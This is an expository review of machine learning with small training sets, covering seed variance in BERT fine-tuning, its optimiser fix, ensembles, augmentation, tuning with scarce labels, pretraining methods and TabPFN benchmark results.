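Most of these training sets were large, so underspecification also occurs outside small data, and more labels from the same source may not fix it. A small dataset can also make the models differ even on ordinary new cases. Researchers who fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, disagreed about how much of this difference was due to the size of the dataset.

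### The dispute over fine-tuning BERT

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the random seeds between runs on the same task. Just 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, those in the added layer, started at random. On the largest task, with 67,000 training sentences, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.3 percentage points. It was 6.9 points on the smallest task, RTE, in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from another and has 2,500 sentence pairs to train on.

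Dodge and colleagues used one seed for the starting weights and another for the order of the examples, and trained with every combination to separate the two effects. Both contributed about equally to the differences between runs. On the three smaller tasks, some runs collapsed partway through training and ended up almost always giving the most common answer. Earlier researchers had blamed such failures on the small number of examples, or on the model forgetting what it had learned in pretraining.

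Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested the first explanation. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT on each set with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, no runs failed on two tasks and only one failed on the third. The spread across seeds was then almost the same as with the full data, although average performance was lower, as expected with fewer examples.

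The failed runs had not learned even their training examples, so they had not overfitted. Their training loss stayed near 0.69 (−log ½), the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability. The gradients in the lower layers had shrunk almost to zero, so those layers barely changed.

Part of the cause lay in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. BERT's creators used a variant of Adam, a common optimiser that divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this, but the BERT variant did not. With Adam's usual settings, this makes step t too large by a factor of (1 − 0.9ᵗ)/√(1 − 0.999ᵗ), which is about 6.5 at step 10, 3.2 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000. Training on a large dataset takes many thousands of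 steps, most of them after the error has faded, but three passes through a small dataset can end within a few hundred steps, while the error is still large.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues reached the same diagnosis at about the same time in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (2020). Without the correction, 24 of their 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring it removed most of the failures. They also found that three passes through the training data were too few for small datasets. On a task with three possible answers, reduced to 1,000 examples, longer training raised the average score from 52.2% to 67.5% and lowered the standard deviation from 4.2 points to 1.1.

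Mosbach and colleagues combined the correction with 20 passes through the data. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the scores over 25 seeds. The scores are accuracy for RTE, F1 for paraphrases, and a correlation for grammar, where guessing scores 0.

| Task | Training examples | Commonest answer | Original recipe | Repaired recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,491 | 53 | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
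| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,669 | 75 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 0 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Much of the instability therefore came from a training recipe designed for larger datasets. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that training set size is in itself unrelated to stability. Their evidence supports this at 1,000 examples, but they did not test 100.

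### What the repairs left unexplained

Even after the repairs, runs with almost the same training loss performed differently on new examples. Mosbach and colleagues described these remaining differences but could not explain them. With 1,000 training examples and a tuned number of steps, Zhang and colleagues still found standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the task.

The spread of scores also understates how much the models differ. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) fine-tuned BERT with the corrected optimiser for five passes and counted how often two runs gave different answers to the same test item. On RTE, two runs disagreed on 13.8% of items, although the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.8 points. RTE has two possible answers, so exactly one run is right when two disagree. At the average accuracy of 71.3%, a second run gets wrong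 about one in ten of the items that the first got right. Score spread and disagreement can also rank training methods differently. On the paraphrase task, Mixout gave the steadiest scores of the five methods compared, but models trained with it disagreed with one another almost as often as models trained without it.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, extended the comparison to 13 language tasks with five seeds each. Their full title refers to large language models, but they tested only RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT of about the same size. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on a large question-matching task and 18.2 points, around an average of 69.6%, on a second benchmark's version of RTE. Three runs at 85% and two at 50% would produce nearly the same RTE figures, so some of these runs may have collapsed as earlier ones did.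 The correlation between training-set size and spread was only −0.25, and one task with a fairly large training set had a standard deviation of 12 points. This supports the view that the number of examples explains only part of the spread.

Individual answers changed between runs even when accuracy barely did. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within a fraction of a point of 85%, but two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions. One of the figures for the paraphrase task cannot be right, however. The paper reports that runs averaged 90.3% accuracy but that pairs of runs were both correct on only 52.3% of items. Two models that are each right 90.3% of the time must both be right on at least 80.6% of items.

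### Fifty runs at every training size

Most of these studies kept the training examples fixed and varied the seed. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *A Tale of Two Variances*. They used six datasets, two of them artificial, in which the model predicts a number, such as demand for hired bicycles in Seoul, electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, or the movement of a robot arm (Kin8nm). For each of nine training sizes between 10 and 2,000 examples, they drew 50 training sets, trained a small network with two hidden layers on each, and measured every model on the same large test set. Because the examples and the seed changed together, the results don't show how much of the spread came from each.

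The models predict a range of likely values rather than a single number. The researchers scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when the range is narrow and close to the true value. They compared four methods. In the simplest, a single network outputs a best guess and a variance for its uncertainty. An ensemble averages five such networks. The other two methods derive the uncertainty from repeated predictions, either with random units switched off (MC dropout) or with randomly drawn weights.

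With MC dropout, the spread between runs shrank steadily as the training set grew, as one would expect. With the single network and the ensemble, it rose to a sharp peak at a middle size on three of the datasets. The table gives the training size at which each dataset had the largest relative error, which is the typical distance between a single run and the average of all 50 runs, as a percentage of that average.

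| Dataset | Single network: worst size | Relative error | Chance of landing within 10% | MC dropout: worst relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul bicycles | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| Tetouan electricity | 20 | 77.3% | 0% | 18.1% |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| Protein structure | 10 | 25.9% | 28.1% | 17.6% |
| Artificial linear data | 10 | 22.1% | 29.6% | 26.4% |

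On the sixth dataset, which the researchers generated themselves, the spread fell steadily for all four methods. On the Seoul data, 5.9% corresponds to about three runs in 50. Averaging five networks hardly helped there, with a relative error of 91.4%. The relative error of 93.6% is uncertain, because the appendix gives an average score of 0.95 at that size with a standard deviation of 0.48, which would make the relative error about 50%. The figures for Tetouan and the robot arm do agree with the appendix. Even an error of 50% would make a single run nearly useless as an estimate.

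The averages also rose and fell as the number of examples grew. On the robot-arm data, the single network scored 0.81 with 10 examples, 0.62 with 100, 0.83 with 500 and 0.27 with 1,000. A team with 500 examples would have done no better than one with 10, much as in double descent.

Zhan and colleagues trace the peaks mainly to the loss. For a true value y, a guess μ and a stated variance σ², the usual loss is

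½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The gradient of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the predicted mean μ is −(y − μ)/σ², where σ² is the predicted variance. If a network predicts a large variance early in training, this gradient becomes tiny, and its poor estimate of the mean barely improves. The large errors then keep the predicted variance high. A few runs get stuck this way and move the average far from the typical result.

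A modified loss called β-NLL makes the gradient shrink in proportion to 1/σ instead of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation the network predicts. For σ = 10, the correction is then a tenth of its full size rather than a hundredth. With this loss, the peaks disappeared on all three datasets, and the spread fell steadily as the training set grew. Other remedies helped less on the robot-arm data, where the spread stayed irregular after training four times as long, or after training five or ten networks and keeping the best. No peak appeared in four classification tasks, where the network does not predict a variance.

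The remedy does not establish the full mechanism, and every result comes from one small type of network. Still, as with BERT, a small training set exposed a weakness in the training procedure, and changing the procedure removed most of the extra variation.

Training only a few parameters does not prevent this variation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a method for teaching a vision-language model to find objects from ten labelled images. The method leaves the model unchanged and trains only one to three short lists of numbers, which are inserted into the input. Across eight datasets with three seeds each, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. On a dataset of lacrosse images, the three runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 out of 100. Testing one trained model three times changed the score by at most about half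 a point on average, so the variation arose in training.

LoRA, which adjusts the model's own weights and trained 175 million parameters in this comparison, gave steadier results than the paper's method on six of the eight datasets. The paper attributes this to the tiny number of parameters in its method. The two methods used learning rates that differed a hundredfold, which could also explain some of the gap. The paper's main results came from a lucky seed. It averaged 11.9 across seven datasets, while the two added seeds averaged 9.2 and 8.9. These averages leave out the eighth dataset because its figures conflict between the paper's tables.

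### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed for a reliable average depends on how much their scores vary. If r is the relative error of a single run, the average of about (1.96 × r/0.1)² runs will fall within 10% of the true average 95% of the time. That means 4 runs when r is 10%, 16 when it is 20%, and 31 when it is 28%, as in the soft-prompting check. When r is 93.6%, it means 337 runs, and a team in that position should fix its training instead. The formula assumes that scores cluster around their average. When most runs succeed and a few collapse, a typical run doesn't score near the average, so a list of all the scores is more informative.

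Comparing two methods takes more runs than measuring one. The standard deviation on RTE was still 2.7 points after the repairs, so the difference between two averages of five runs has a typical error of 1.7 points, and an apparent gain of 2 points could easily be luck. With ten runs per method, the error falls to 1.2 points.

A small number of runs also gives a poor estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation may be anywhere from half to six times the one measured from three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured from ten. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will collapse and a 35% chance that none of ten will. It takes 29 runs to reduce the chance of missing the failure to below 5%.

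These results justify ten runs as a working rule for a small classifier, and about 30 if any run has collapsed or the relative error is above 20%. Five can be enough if the scores lie within a point or so of one another. Zhang and colleagues also recommend five or ten runs, but for picking the best model on the validation set. They found that with many more runs, the chosen model's test score began to fall because the choice depended increasingly on luck. Extra runs also don't reduce the error from a small test set.

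Each run should use a new draw of training examples as well as a new seed. Zhan and colleagues drew from pools of thousands, but small projects have far fewer examples. If a team has 500 labels and trains on 400 at a time, any two of its training sets share at least 300 examples. Its runs will therefore tend to be more alike than runs on freshly collected data, and the team will probably underestimate the spread.

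## Which training methods get more out of the same few examples?

A team with 500 labels can often get a better and steadier model without collecting more. Methods that use no outside data do this by adding an assumption about the task, for example that a mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat. The assumption substitutes for missing examples, so the method helps when the assumption holds and can make the model worse when it does not.

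### Altered copies of the training images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples under their original labels. At each pass, the program randomly shifts, crops, flips or recolours every image. This assumes that the changes don't affect the correct label, which depends on the task. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) flipped pictures of skin lesions and satellite images both horizontally and vertically, because neither has a right way up. They did not flip images of medieval manuscripts, which their networks classified by style of script, because mirrored handwriting does not occur in real books.

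Flipping training images horizontally can harm a network that is learning to tell the letters b and d apart, because a flipped b looks like a d but keeps the label b. If the two letters are mirror images and equally common, flipping each image with probability q has the same effect as mislabelling a fraction q of the letters at random. With q = 0.1, the network can still learn the difference, but it needs about 1.6 times as many examples. With q = 0.5, a common setting, half of the d-shaped training images carry the label b. The network may memorise individual training images, but it can do no better than guessing on new letters, however many examples are added. Rotation by 180 degrees causes the same problem for 6 and 9.

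### Restraining the fit

Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each training step also shrinks the weights a little. It assumes that a model with small weights is closer to the truth than one that fits every example exactly. In the worked example of Nakkiran's linear model, the best penalty lowers the excess risk from 2.60 to about 0.43 with 90 examples, but only from 0.76 to about 0.64 with 50, where most of the error comes from signal the model has missed. Too strong a penalty shrinks the signal along with the noise, and an extreme one makes the model predict zero for everything. The right strength depends on the signal and the noise, which a team does not know in advance.

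Dropout relies on several units carrying the information the network needs, so that the network can do without any one of them. In a linear model, dropping each input with probability p and multiplying the rest by 1/(1 − p) adds, on average, a penalty of p/(1 − p) × Σwⱼ²xⱼ² to the squared error. If a single input determines the answer exactly, dropout with p = 0.5 gives that input half its correct weight, which halves every prediction.

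Early stopping assumes that a network learns general patterns before accidental ones. It fails when the network needs more training than the team allows, as with the three-pass recipe for BERT, or when the validation loss rises even though the network's decisions have hardly changed.

Small batches make each gradient noisier, and a common explanation for their benefit is that the noise steers training away from solutions that depend on a few particular examples. This assumes that a handful of images still represents the task. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs by the mean and variance of the batch, makes that assumption less safe, because eight images give poor estimates of both. Brigato and colleagues' search still tended to choose small batches, often of 8 or 10 images. However, they fixed the number of passes through the data, so a smaller batch also meant more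 training steps. With 500 images and 500 passes, a batch of 10 gives 25,000 steps and a batch of 50 gives 5,000. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of noisier gradients from the effect of more steps.

### Symmetries built into the network

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a pattern it learns in one corner of an image also works in another, without having to be learned from altered copies. Ordinary convolutional networks can still pick up position from the image's borders. A design called Full Convolution reduces this, but it averaged 62.1% in the 2021 benchmark, against 67.9% for an ordinary network. This may be because position is a useful clue when photographers put their subject in the centre, though the benchmark did not test this explanation.

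Other designs fix some of the filters in advance. Deep Hybrid Networks start with preset wavelet filters, which respond to patterns at particular scales and orientations. They scored 91.2% on satellite images, against 90.3% for the ordinary network, but only 52.5% on bird species, against 71.4%. Harmonic Networks are less rigid because they learn how to mix a preset collection of cosine waves into filters. A symmetry built into a network's structure is also harder to undo than a flip setting. For example, a network whose output cannot change under rotation cannot learn to tell a 6 from a 9.

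### A well-tuned ordinary network

Brigato and colleagues compared eight specialised methods, published between 2017 and 2021, with an ordinary network trained on the standard cross-entropy loss. Their six datasets covered everyday objects (two sets), bird species, skin lesions, satellite images and manuscripts, with 30 to 80 images per category. For every method and dataset, they tried 100 to 250 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and the method's own settings, and chose between them using about 40% of the training images. They then retrained ten times on all the training images and measured accuracy on a separate test set, giving each category equal weight.

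The ordinary network averaged 67.9% across the six datasets. Harmonic Networks averaged 68.7%, and every other method was at least three points below the ordinary network.

The original papers reported gains because they compared their methods with ordinary networks trained with settings borrowed from large datasets. An ordinary network trained on 500 everyday photographs reached about 46% accuracy with a typical default (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0001) and about 58% with the best combination of the two. The tuned weight decay was 4 to 180 times the default, depending on the dataset.

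Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, repeated the exercise with ten methods and five datasets, drawing three different training samples from each of four datasets. They also listed the published figures beside their own. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the specialised method first and the ordinary network second.

| Method | Images | Original paper | Claimed gain | After tuning both | Gain |
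|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | Everyday objects | 54.7 v. 46.5 | +8.2 | 53.8 v. 55.2 | −1.3 |
| Harmonic Networks | Everyday objects | 58.4 v. 52.2 | +6.2 | 58.0 v. 55.2 | +2.8 |
| Cosine loss | Birds | 67.6 v. 51.9 | +15.7 | 66.9 v. 70.8 | −3.9 |
| Auxiliary learning | Birds | 44.5 v. 37.2 | +7.3 | 56.0 v. 65.8 | −9.8 |

The re-evaluation used different training samples from the original papers and a slightly harder version of the everyday-object test set, which contains no near-copies of training images. Even so, three of the four specialised methods scored within about a point of their published figures. The ordinary networks gained between 3 and 29 points.

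Harmonic Networks came first on all five datasets in 2022, averaging 74.0%, against 70.2% for the tuned ordinary network and 57.7% for the untuned one. Tuning therefore added about 12 points, and the best specialised method about 4 more. On everyday objects, the ordinary network had beaten Harmonic Networks in 2021, when there was only one sampled training set, but new samples and fresh tuning reversed the order. Nearly all these results come from residual networks, so they may not carry over to transformers.

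*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) tests a new loss function on subsets of 2,000 and 5,000 images. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares networks on ten medical datasets with 50 images per category and no augmentation. Leaving out augmentation makes the architecture's contribution easier to see, but the contests on small image sets suggest that augmentation is a large part of what works in practice.

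In the 2021 edition of the contest that Bruintjes and colleagues ran, Barz, Brigato and colleagues (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge*, entered an ordinary network with strong augmentation and careful tuning. It scored 69.7%, against 31.2% for the organisers' untuned network, and finished about five points behind the winner. They measured what most of the steps contributed:

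| Step | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding the validation images to the final training set | 10 |
| Averaging predictions over 30 altered copies of each test image | 5 |
| Averaging 20 networks | 3.6 |
| Using a deeper network | 3.6 |
| Doubling the training time | 0.5 |

The best entry in the contest's history reached 78.7%. On the four tasks they could compare, Bruintjes and colleagues found that the winners scored around 15 points below the leaders on similar tasks with plentiful data. Entries with more kinds of augmentation and more varied networks tended to score higher, although stronger teams may simply have used more of both. The organisers had hoped that methods with built-in prior knowledge would win, and offered a jury prize for them, but these methods played a small part overall. The exception was outlining basketball players, where a method of this kind won every year.

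### Averaging several networks

If M networks make predictions with variance v, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). With ρ = 0.5, five networks cut the variance to 0.6v and ten cut it to 0.55v, but adding more can't bring it below 0.5v. Barz and colleagues saw the same levelling off, as 20 networks were only 0.2 points better than 10.

Averaging networks relies on them making different mistakes. In the linear model, averaging runs from different random starts shrinks the part of the weights that training does not change. It does not recover signal missing from the examples or remove noise that the runs have fitted, because all the runs train on the same examples.

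An ensemble of 20 networks takes more computation to run than one such network, so a fair test compares models that use the same amount of computation. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2021) compares an ensemble of 20 small networks with one deep network and one wide network, each needing about as many arithmetic operations per prediction as the ensemble. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

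| Images per category | One deep network (110 layers) | One wide network (8 layers) | Twenty small networks (8 layers each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 32.1% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 43.7% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 51.2% | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| 250 | 63.0% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The ensemble was more accurate in nearly every comparison across four image collections. The wide network matched it when there were 250 images in each of 100 categories. On photographs of house numbers with ten examples per digit, the ensemble was 14.0% accurate and the single networks about 16.5%. Guessing gives 10%, and averaging networks that have learned almost nothing does not help.

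Brigato and Iocchi suggest that ensembles learn simpler functions, because small changes to an image altered an ensemble's output less than a single network's. But Brigato and Iocchi used standard training settings, and the tuned single network in the later benchmarks also scored between 55% and 58% with 50 images per category. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from comparing it with poorly tuned networks. Barz and colleagues found that averaging still helped after careful tuning.

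### Which examples go into the set

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, studied the objects infants see at mealtimes. Fourteen infants aged 7 to 11 months wore head cameras at home, and the researchers analysed 87 mealtimes for eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the three most common objects for 78%. Views of the same cup were often very similar but sometimes very different. The usual advice for a small training set, by contrast, is to make it as varied as possible.

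The researchers then built training sets with a similar "lumpy" mixture and compared them with uniform sets of the same size. One pair used 3,600 computer renderings of six kinds of object. In the lumpy set, one object appeared in 35% of each category's images, while in the uniform set each of the category's six objects appeared in about 17%. The other pair used 1,500 photographs of animal faces. The uniform set had 250 animals per species with one picture each, and the lumpy set had about 190 animals, one of which appeared many times.

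They trained three types of network from scratch, 62 runs in all, and tested them on objects and animals absent from training. The lumpy sets gave better results for every type of network and both kinds of image. The average advantage was 3.83, presumably in percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 4.8.

The gain is small, and its cause is uncertain. In the animal-face experiments, the researchers made extra views of the most common animal by mirroring its pictures, so some of the benefit could come from ordinary data augmentation. The experiments with renderings avoided this problem, but every run used the same 12 test objects. Ramirez and colleagues also note that they did not separate the effect of unequal frequencies from that of varied views. The results give a team that can photograph only a few objects some reason to photograph them from many angles, but they are weak evidence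 for choosing repeated objects over new ones.

### Tuning when validation labels are scarce

Tuning also needs labels, and a small validation set gives only a rough measure of accuracy. If a team holds out 200 of its 500 labels for validation and the true accuracy is 58%, the measured accuracy is typically off by 3.5 points. That is precise enough to reject a setting that lowers accuracy by 12 points, but not to rank several good ones. In the 2022 benchmark, the settings found for the cosine loss scored about five points below the best in a grid evaluated on the test images, though that best score is somewhat too high because it was selected on those images. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning on realistically small validation sets still raised test scores on four medical datasets, despite an earlier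 warning that it might be futile.

Once the team has chosen its settings, it can retrain on everything, including the held-out labels. Barz and colleagues gained ten points from this step, though settings that suit 300 examples may be slightly wrong for 500.

Five-fold cross-validation uses every label for both training and validation. It divides the data into five parts, trains five times, validates on a different part each time and averages the scores. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared it with a single held-out fifth for pretrained networks, trying 50 hyperparameter settings with each method. With 100 chest X-rays, the held-out fifth is 20 images, of which about five show pneumonia. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Cross-validation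 reduced the gap between the winning setting's validation and test scores by 0.116 with 100 X-rays, and by 0.012 with 3,000. The final models were about equally good, so the extra computing, 250 training runs instead of 50, improved the performance estimate but not the model. Drawing a new held-out fifth for each setting usually gave a larger gap than keeping the same one.

A team can also tune without any validation labels. *Twin* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2024) trains a network for each combination in a grid of learning rates and weight decays. If no network fits the training set perfectly, *Twin* chooses the one with the lowest training loss. Once networks do fit it perfectly, training loss no longer separates good ones from bad, so the method favors networks with smaller weights. Across 37 combinations of dataset and network, accuracy with the chosen settings was on average 1.28 points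 away from accuracy with settings picked on the test set itself. The rule rests partly on an observed pattern between training and test loss, which need not hold everywhere. It also covers only the learning rate and weight decay, so a team still needs validation labels, or knowledge of the task, to decide how strongly to augment its images.

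## How far does pretraining remove the need for many examples?

Most networks in the comparisons above started from random weights. From a few hundred images, they had to learn both to detect edges, textures and shapes and to recognize which of these distinguish one bird species from another. A pretrained network has already learned to detect such features from other data, so training on the small dataset only has to select and combine them.

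The earlier formula for Nakkiran's linear model gives an excess risk of 1.01 with 400 raw features, 500 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, about the same as always predicting zero in the earlier worked example. If pretraining condensed the same signal into 20 features, the excess risk would be 0.010. This reduction depends on the 20 features carrying the whole signal. If they leave out a distinction that the task needs, no number of labels can recover it while the features stay fixed.

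### From a prompt to full fine-tuning

The four main ways to use a pretrained network differ in how many parameters they adjust. The table lists these counts for a network with about 86 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 output features that sorts items into ten categories. The last column is a rough guide, because the point at which one method overtakes another varies widely between tasks.

| Method | What training changes | Numbers adjusted | Labels it tends to suit |
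|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Nothing | 0 | Up to a few dozen |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | One new output layer | 7,690 | Dozens to several hundred |
| Small adapters (LoRA, rank 8) | Corrections to two weight matrices per layer, and the output layer | about 303,000 | Several hundred to a few thousand |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | about 86 million | Thousands |

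In few-shot prompting, the user puts some labelled examples into a language model's input before the new case. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples influence the answer through attention, which a transformer uses to weigh each part of its input against the others. A few examples mostly clarify what the categories mean. The drawbacks are that the answers are sensitive to the choice and order of examples, as described earlier, and that the model must process the examples again for each new batch of cases unless the software stores the intermediate results.

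In *Fine-Tuning, Prompting, In-Context Learning and Instruction-Tuning* (2024), Pecher, Srba and Bielikova estimated how many labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to outperform a large prompted one. It needed up to 100 on text tasks with many categories and up to 5,000 on yes-or-no tasks. Allowing for variation between runs typically doubled or tripled these numbers. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the numbers are probably higher now.

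A linear probe, which is a linear classifier on frozen features, needs only one pass of each example through the pretrained network. The program then fits a logistic regression to the output features. With a penalty on large weights, this regression has a single best solution, so the random seed no longer matters. It also takes seconds to fit, so a team can repeat it over many splits of its data. The sea-animal classifier described earlier was a linear probe.

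Adapters make limited changes to the network itself. LoRA, the most common kind, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where W stays frozen and only the two thin matrices A and B are trained. If W is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, A and B together hold 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. B starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained network unchanged. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA matched full fine-tuning of language models on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a team that reuses the full fine-tuning rate will underestimate LoRA.

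Full fine-tuning can damage the features that made pretraining useful. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trace this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* to the new output layer, which starts with random weights and so produces misleading gradients at first. These gradients change the pretrained features for the kinds of input in the training set but not for other inputs, so the two sets of features no longer fit together. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the frozen features) on new cases from the same source, but 7 points less accurate on cases from a different source. Training the linear classifier first and then fine-tuning the whole model avoided most of the damage.

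### TabPFN, a network that reads a whole dataset

For a long time, pretraining was hard to apply to tables, such as patient records or soil measurements, because the columns of one table usually have nothing to do with those of the next. The standard method for tables is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The main programs for this are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. TabPFN, now developed by the German company Prior Labs, is instead pretrained on the task of learning from small tables.

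In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a program to generate the pretraining tables. For each table, the program randomly chooses a size and difficulty, then generates a network of cause and effect that links hidden quantities. It feeds random noise into the network's starting points and passes the values along the links. Each link applies a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise. The program picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the answer to predict, then distorts some values and deletes others to imitate messy real data.

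The researchers generated about 100 million such tables. In each, they hid the answers for some rows and trained a transformer to predict them from the other rows. This training took two weeks on eight graphics cards and is done only once. A team can then give the model its labelled rows and the rows it wants predictions for, and the model returns the predictions in a single pass without changing its weights.

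In the last step of Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the network gives every labelled row a weight for predicting the category of a new row. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a labelled row gets a larger weight the better its internal representation matches that of the new row. The predicted probability of a category is the sum of the weights of the labelled rows in that category, averaged over several parallel sets of weights. If three labelled rows have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third are "yes", the probability of "yes" is 0.7.

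The network has, in effect, learned to approximate Bayesian prediction. The ideal prediction averages over every mechanism that could have produced the table, weighted by how common each is in the synthetic data and how well it fits the labelled rows. A few rows can be enough because most conceivable patterns are already unlikely under the synthetic data. The model's stated uncertainty also depends on the synthetic data, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. If real data come from a mechanism that is rare in the synthetic data, the model can be confident and wrong.

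The computation in tabular foundation models seems to be fairly simple. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the transformer layers of eight such models with a single linear step, and the median loss in AUROC was at most 0.002. When they kept only one layer, the largest loss was on a table whose labels follow a logical rule about its columns.

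### TabPFN against tuned decision trees

The claims for TabPFN have grown with each version, and some of the figures exaggerate its advantage. Hollmann and colleagues reported an average score of 0.952 for tuned TabPFN and 0.822 for tuned CatBoost on classification tables of up to 10,000 rows. These scores set the best method on each table to 1 and the worst to 0, so a difference of 0.01 in AUROC can become a large difference in score. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that this version beat XGBoost with default settings, a weak baseline, on every classification table of up to 10,000 rows and on 87% of larger ones. The same report shows TabPFN-2.5 ahead of tuned tree models on TabArena, a public collection of 51 tables.

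TabPFN-3 won at least 80% of its TabArena comparisons with tuned and averaged versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. The table gives later TabArena figures from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Elo is a rating in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. The third column estimates the share of a model's error that switching to the best method for each dataset would remove.

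| Model | Elo | Room for improvement | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% | 1.8 s |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 11.0% | 1.3 s |
| RealMLP (a conventional neural network), tuned | 1474 | 14.3% | 2,951 s |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1404 | 16.4% | 417 s |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1394 | 16.1% | 1,346 s |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1352 | 17.1% | 693 s |

An Elo rating counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and the smallest TabArena tables have about 500 training rows. Most of the tables are also divided at random into training and test rows, which assumes that the rows are independent and identically distributed (IID). *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional ones under harder conditions. It used 142 datasets, selected from 1,128. Some require predictions for groups absent from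 training, such as a new hospital, and others for a later period.

The pretrained models performed best on tables with 100 to 10,000 training rows and on randomly split data. They were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets and tied for best on another fifth. They did worse than tuned conventional models on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. After controlling for grouping and table size, the researchers found that neither predicting a later period nor having many columns made a significant difference.

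These results support TabPFN as a good first choice for a team with 500 labelled rows, provided the rows are unrelated. Small projects often have related rows, such as several scans of each patient. For grouped data like this, the claim that TabPFN generally outperforms boosted trees does not hold, at least for the versions tested. Four of the ten authors work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. This makes the criticism more credible and the favourable result on small tables less independent.

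Prior Labs responded by training TabPFN-3.5 on more synthetic tables with grouped rows. The new model ranks first overall on the *Beyond IID* collection, though tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large data. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best competitors, but only after a change to the test. The original procedure deletes the column that identifies the group. When Prior Labs kept it, the model's rating rose from 1240 to 1288 and its rank from sixth to first. The change is defensible because conventional models already benefit from the groups during tuning. However, when Prior Labs checked whether the column also helped rival models, it tested only untuned versions.

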